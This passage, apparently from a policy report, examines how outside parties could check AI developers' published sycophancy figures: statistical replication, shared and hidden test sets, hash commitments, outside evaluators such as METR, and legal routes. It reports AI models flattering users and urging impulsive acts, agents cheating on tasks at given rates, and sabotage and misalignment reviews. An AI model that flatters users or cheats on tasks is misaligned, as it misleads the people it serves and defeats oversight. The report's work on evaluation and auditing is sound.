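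A replication with new prompts is a different test from the developer's, so finding no improvement does not show that the developer's number is false. Finding an improvement supports the claim that sycophancy fell, but a 60 percent drop on one set of prompts does not confirm a 64 percent drop on another.

A checker should also distinguish a result that rules out a large improvement from one that is inconclusive. Suppose the old model is sycophantic on 24 of 200 prompts and the new one on 20. The rate has fallen by two percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of four points to a fall of eight, so a large improvement remains possible. With the same rates on 2,000 prompts, the interval would run from a fall of just above zero to a fall of about four points. The checker could then say that any improvement on these prompts was small.

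When the result differs from the developer's, changing one thing at a time can help explain why. The checker can regrade the saved replies with a definition of sycophancy closer to the developer's, then try milder prompts with the original grader, then enter some of the prompts in the chat app. If one of these changes closes the gap, it probably explains most of the difference. If the gap remains after all three, the checker has a good reason to ask the developer for its raw responses.

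Publishing everything lets other people find mistakes. Keough released 10,792 judge scores with the judge's written reasons, and disclosed that 433 of the 8,830 replies came from repeated runs. Counting each prompt only once changed the rise in sycophancy between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 from 0.74 to 0.78 and did not change the conclusion. But the records did not identify which model had judged each reply, and the software could switch to a different judge when it reached a usage limit, so nobody can rule out that the judge changed partway through.

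## Arranging third-party checks and shared test sets

On their own, outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's private test, query the version of GPT-4o it used as a baseline, or examine the live chats it used to calculate its online figures. They need OpenAI to cooperate, or a law that requires it to.

### What officials and researchers have asked for

Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* appeared on 3 November 2025, a week after OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT handles users in distress. The paper criticizes OpenAI for not explaining why it measured some mental health problems and left out others, such as substance abuse. OpenAI had also warned that later figures might not be comparable. The paper calls for consistent criteria and for measures that track the same harm over time, instead of "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics".

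Georgetown listed 17 measures. The most relevant to a sycophancy figure are independent audits, which government agencies would conduct or at least be able to review, and a public commitment to release sycophancy results before each rollout. Georgetown also wants companies to publish internal research on whether memory and long sessions make sycophancy worse, to search their training data for rewards for agreement, and to tell staff how to report safety concerns to regulators without retaliation. Telling staff this could matter as much as an audit, since some OpenAI employees were uneasy about the April 2025 update before anyone outside the company had seen it.

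On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Attorneys General, 2025). They asked for 16 changes and wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. Several of their requests match Georgetown's almost word for word, including the request to release test results before rollouts. They went further than Georgetown on access, asking companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish "without prior approval from the company". The office of the Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the four that led the group, also asked the companies to schedule meetings.

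None of the companies made any commitments in their first responses. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns in it. The rest of OpenAI's statement was about training ChatGPT to recognise distress and did not mention audits or publishing results. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not replied by publication. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, published more than seven months after the January deadline, still had no sycophancy score.

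Full compliance with the attorneys general's requests would still leave gaps. A developer could satisfy the request for results before rollouts by publishing one unexplained number, such as 0.052. The attorneys general did not ask for baselines, sample sizes or continued access to old models. The table lists their requests and Georgetown's alongside six arrangements that would fill different gaps.

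| Arrangement | Did either ask for it? | What it could verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition and public test set | Partly: Georgetown wants consistent criteria | Whether models from different developers and years differ on the same test | Agreeing on what counts |
| Hidden test set in neutral hands | No | Whether an improvement holds on prompts the developer has not seen | Writing new prompts every year |
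| Published fingerprint of a private test | No | That the test did not change after the developer saw the results | Almost nothing |
| Outside evaluator running the developer's test | Yes, in the general form of audits | The published number itself | Staff time and legal terms |
| Research access to old snapshots | No | The baseline's score | Computing capacity |
| Audited sampling of real conversations | Only as part of a general audit | Online figures such as the 69 percent | Privacy safeguards and reading time |

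### A common definition and test set

A regulator may be unable to compare two developers' low sycophancy scores if each developer uses its own definition. The attorneys general apply the word "sycophancy" to a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They include replies that fuel anger or urge impulsive actions, wording taken from OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update. Anthropic's Opus 5 card counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. If a model encourages a user's anger at his sister, the attorneys general would call that sycophantic, but Anthropic's judge would have to decide whether it was excessive agreement.

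A standards body, or a group of developers and outside researchers, could define a few separate scores, such as one for undue praise, one for giving in to users on facts, one for siding with users' opinions and one for coldness. A single combined score would hide trade-offs between these. Each developer would run the same public prompts on its new model and the predecessor, use the same two graders, and publish every score in the system card.

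Such a test is cheap to run because a set the size of *FIGS* needs about 2,500 replies per model, far fewer than Anthropic's internal audit used. The drafters could start from two public collections of sycophancy prompts that Georgetown Law pointed to in July 2025, one of which Anthropic had posted. They would need more time to agree on borderline cases.

Developers can fairly object that they will all end up training towards a public test, deliberately or not, until the scores mean little, so a public set needs a hidden one beside it. But even a public test that developers have trained towards lets outsiders check a developer's score by rerunning the test, which nobody can do with OpenAI's 0.052.

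Anthropic took a step in this direction in May 2026, when it donated Petri to Meridian Labs. It compared the move to when it gave the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

When Anthropic compared its 4.5 models with their rivals in 2025, it owned the tool, chose the scenarios and ran the comparison. Since the donation, Anthropic can still run comparisons, but Meridian Labs decides when the scenarios and the judge's default instructions change. Rivals therefore have less reason to suspect that the next version of the tool will favour Claude.

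The donation does not oblige any developer to run Petri or publish the results, and Anthropic still uses its internal audit for the sycophancy scores in its system cards. Petri's scenarios are also public, so they may end up in models' training data. Checkers choose their own judge and settings, so two checkers' scores may not be comparable even if both report them honestly. Meridian Labs could make scores comparable by fixing the scenarios and judges in a named version and keeping a public table of results. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can adapt Petri to one behaviour, by making it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Nobody seems to have adapted it for sycophancy on that scale.

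### A hidden set held by a neutral body

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, shows how a hidden test set can work. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result, but keep the test items private so that the items stay out of training data. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Its leading benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

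Readers can't directly compare any two developers' sycophancy figures. A shared sycophancy benchmark could make this possible, as the cheating benchmark does for cheating. One organisation ran the same 25 scenarios on three models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

A neutral body would need to refresh its sycophancy test set while keeping scores comparable from year to year. For example, it could keep a set of 1,000 prompts, and each year publish 250 of them and write 250 replacements. It could use the remaining 750 to compare one year's scores with the next, and readers could use the published ones to judge what kind of flattery the test provokes.

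The prompts are hard to keep secret because the tester has to send them to the developer's own endpoint, where the developer could log them. A contract can forbid that, and the tester can check for violations by comparing the model's results on old prompts with its results on the yearly replacements. If a model flatters on 6 percent of the 750 old prompts but 12 percent of the 250 new ones, the gap is about three times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. The new prompts might be harder, so the tester should also run a model released before either group was written. If that model does equally well on both groups, the newer one has probably learned from the old prompts.

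The bigger objection is that readers of results from a hidden set must trust its holder instead of the developer. Gray Swan, for instance, has also run security tests that Anthropic published in its system cards, so it has a working relationship with a company it ranks. Publishing expired prompts answers part of this objection, since readers could then spot a careless or slanted test, though a year late. Funding from a public body, or equal contributions from every developer, would answer more of it. Writing and checking 250 good prompts a year is a modest job for a small team.

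### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

A developer that insists on keeping its test private can still prove that it did not alter it later. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. Cryptographers use hashes this way in what they call commitment schemes. It would work as follows:

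1. Before testing the new model, the developer puts everything that defines the test into one file. That means the prompts, the grading instructions, the exact versions of the grader and both models, the number of runs and the rule for calculating the score.
2. It adds a long random string, so that nobody can guess a likely file and confirm the guess.
3. It publishes the hash with a date.
4. After the launch, an auditor receives the file and calculates the hash again. If the two match, the file has not changed since that date.

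The developer can also reveal some prompts and keep the rest secret. It hashes each prompt with its own random string, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a prompt was in a set of 1,000, it discloses the prompt, its random string and about ten other hashes, and anyone can use these to recalculate the published hash. A journalist could pick 20 prompt numbers at random and ask to see those prompts.

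Committing to a test file before scoring the model takes an afternoon. It would have shown whether OpenAI finalized its sycophancy test for GPT-5 before or after seeing the model's score. It can't show that the test was good, or that the developer ran the file it had committed to.

Committing to a test by publishing its fingerprint also leaves room for selection, because a developer can commit to several tests and report only the best result. If a developer commits to ten different tests, the new model is no better than the old one, and each measured difference has a standard error of two percentage points, the best of the ten will show a fall in sycophancy of about three points on average. Readers could detect this selection from a public register if developers had to account for every fingerprint they entered. Developers who need to repair a faulty prompt after committing to it can do so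 openly by publishing a second fingerprint with the reason and reporting the score on both versions.

### An outside evaluator running the developer's own test

To confirm a number like 0.052, someone outside the company has to run its test. The company can allow this without releasing the prompts if the outsider signs a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic already has such agreements for other risks, mostly with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

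Reviewers' access has grown over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and its staff answered questions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a good argument for confidential access.

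Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require redactions, and it used that power heavily in the first month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where the redactions mattered.

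The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests instead of reviewing Anthropic's evidence. The table compares these checks with Gray Swan's tracker.

| Check | What the outsiders used | Control over publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Harm from misaligned models |
| METR, November 2026 | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | AI's effect on the pace of AI research |
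| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Its own tests on an early version of the model | Anthropic printed the results in its card | Research sabotage and awareness of tests |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Its own private tests on released models | Gray Swan publishes everything itself | Misuse and cheating by agents |

None of these checks concerned sycophancy, and only the METR reviews covered the developer's own evidence, but the same method could easily be used for sycophancy claims. An evaluator would receive OpenAI's prompts and grader, run both models, and publish a one-page report without having to release any prompts. The report would state the number of prompts, what the score measures, both models' scores with error bars, the versions tested, and how often human readers agreed with the grader. It should also list any sycophancy tests that OpenAI ran but did not report.

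Such a rerun would probably take days, whereas Brundage and colleagues expect a broad audit to take months. It should also need less redaction. Anthropic said it had removed material that "could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's assessment. A flattery test's size and error rate would hardly help a competitor, so the evaluator should be free to report that a company hid them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to give up the audit.

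METR's record partly answers Gyges. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have published either finding. Gyges is still right about authority, because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

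A developer could meet much of this objection for a sycophancy figure by committing to checks on a fixed number of releases and letting someone else choose the evaluator. Rerunning a sycophancy test also requires less judgement from the evaluator than assessing catastrophic risk, and a second team can repeat it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

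### Research access to old snapshots

An evaluator can rerun a comparison of two models only while both still exist, and OpenAI has already shut down the public endpoint closest to its GPT-4o baseline. Georgetown Law suggests asking companies how many researchers they have given access to their models and how many requests they have refused, but neither Georgetown nor the attorneys general asked for access to retired versions.

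Most of the cost of keeping a retired model available is hardware, because the model has to be loaded on expensive chips to run. A developer could limit this cost by loading its retired models for only a few days each quarter to run jobs that approved researchers had queued. A cheaper option is to run each model several times on a large public set of prompts before retiring it and publish the replies, though nobody could then test the model on new prompts.

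Some retired models were harmful, but that is also a reason to let researchers use them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is probably the best-known sycophantic model, which makes it a natural control. A sycophancy test that gave it a good score would be failing to detect sycophancy, so a developer could publish the withdrawn model's score beside the new model's to show that the test works. Researchers would only need to send the model prompts, not have a copy of it, so the risk of a leak would be small.

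### Audited sampling of real conversations

To check OpenAI's online figures, an auditor would have to draw a sample of conversations from the company's own records, and the details of the draw matter:

- The auditor writes the sampling rule in advance and draws the conversations personally, instead of receiving a selection from the company.
- Both models' conversations come from the same days and the same kinds of user.
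- The readers and the AI grader do not know which model wrote a reply.
- Only counts, rates and error bars leave the building.

How many conversations this takes depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI has not published. If the measured fall came out at exactly 69 percent, as OpenAI reported for free users, the 95 percent interval around it would be as follows:

| Starting rate | 1,000 conversations per model | 10,000 conversations per model |
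|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% to 79% lower | 65% to 73% lower |
| 1% | From 11% higher to 91% lower | 54% to 79% lower |

Reading 20,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person about 17 working weeks. In practice, an AI grader would score all of them and people would check a few hundred, including a larger share of those the grader had flagged.

Privacy is a serious objection, but company staff sometimes read such conversations, as Anthropic's staff did for the guidance study. An auditor could work under the same rules, on the company's machines, after software had removed names and other identifying details. Limiting the sample to users who agree in advance would be more respectful, but those users may not be typical, so the result would no longer be an exact check on OpenAI's figure.

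Delay can also make a check impossible. If OpenAI has deleted the conversations from its 2025 test, nobody can verify the online figures now, whatever access the company grants. It could still save a sample of conversations from its next A/B test for an auditor to examine.

The Attorneys General asked companies to track complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics, a simpler step that would give a rough outside signal. A sudden jump in complaints would be worth investigating. A low count would be weak evidence of low sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery rarely complain about it.

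### Whether the law reaches a sycophancy figure

The new AI laws are mostly about disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that contributes to "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A wrong sycophancy figure would normally fall outside the law, because the harm from flattery is spread across many conversations.

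New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise centres on safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. If those auditors check only a developer's promises about catastrophic risk, they will have no reason to examine the developer's sycophancy test. A developer could change that by writing the test into its published safety framework. SB 53 also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks, so a promise there to run the test on every release would have some legal force.

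The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes a little closer. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation here means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, whereas a sycophantic model more often follows its user's beliefs than steers them. Signatories also have to look for other large-scale risks, and sycophancy that damaged many people's mental health might qualify, but the code has no guidance on how a developer should support a percentage in a system card.

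Consumer-protection law is the most promising route. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the commission has long held that advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. State laws are similar. A launch post's figure of 69 percent less sycophancy is an objective claim about a product. OpenAI would presumably answer that it ran the test and got that result. The dispute would then be over what an ordinary reader takes the number to mean, and whether a private test of unknown size supports that meaning. A company could also argue that a system card is technical documentation and not advertising, but that argument is harder to maintain once the same figure appears in a launch post.

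The Attorneys General also cited their states' bans on deceptive practices, but they complained about sycophantic replies and did not challenge any published figure. If one of them did, the investigation could compel the company to hand over documents, which none of the voluntary arrangements can do. State attorneys general generally have this power, and could use it to get the prompts, the grader and the runs left out of the system card. Federal policy could narrow the states' role in AI, however. Friedman reports that in the week of the letter, President Trump announced an executive order to curb state regulation, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, maintained that such an order could not override state legislation.
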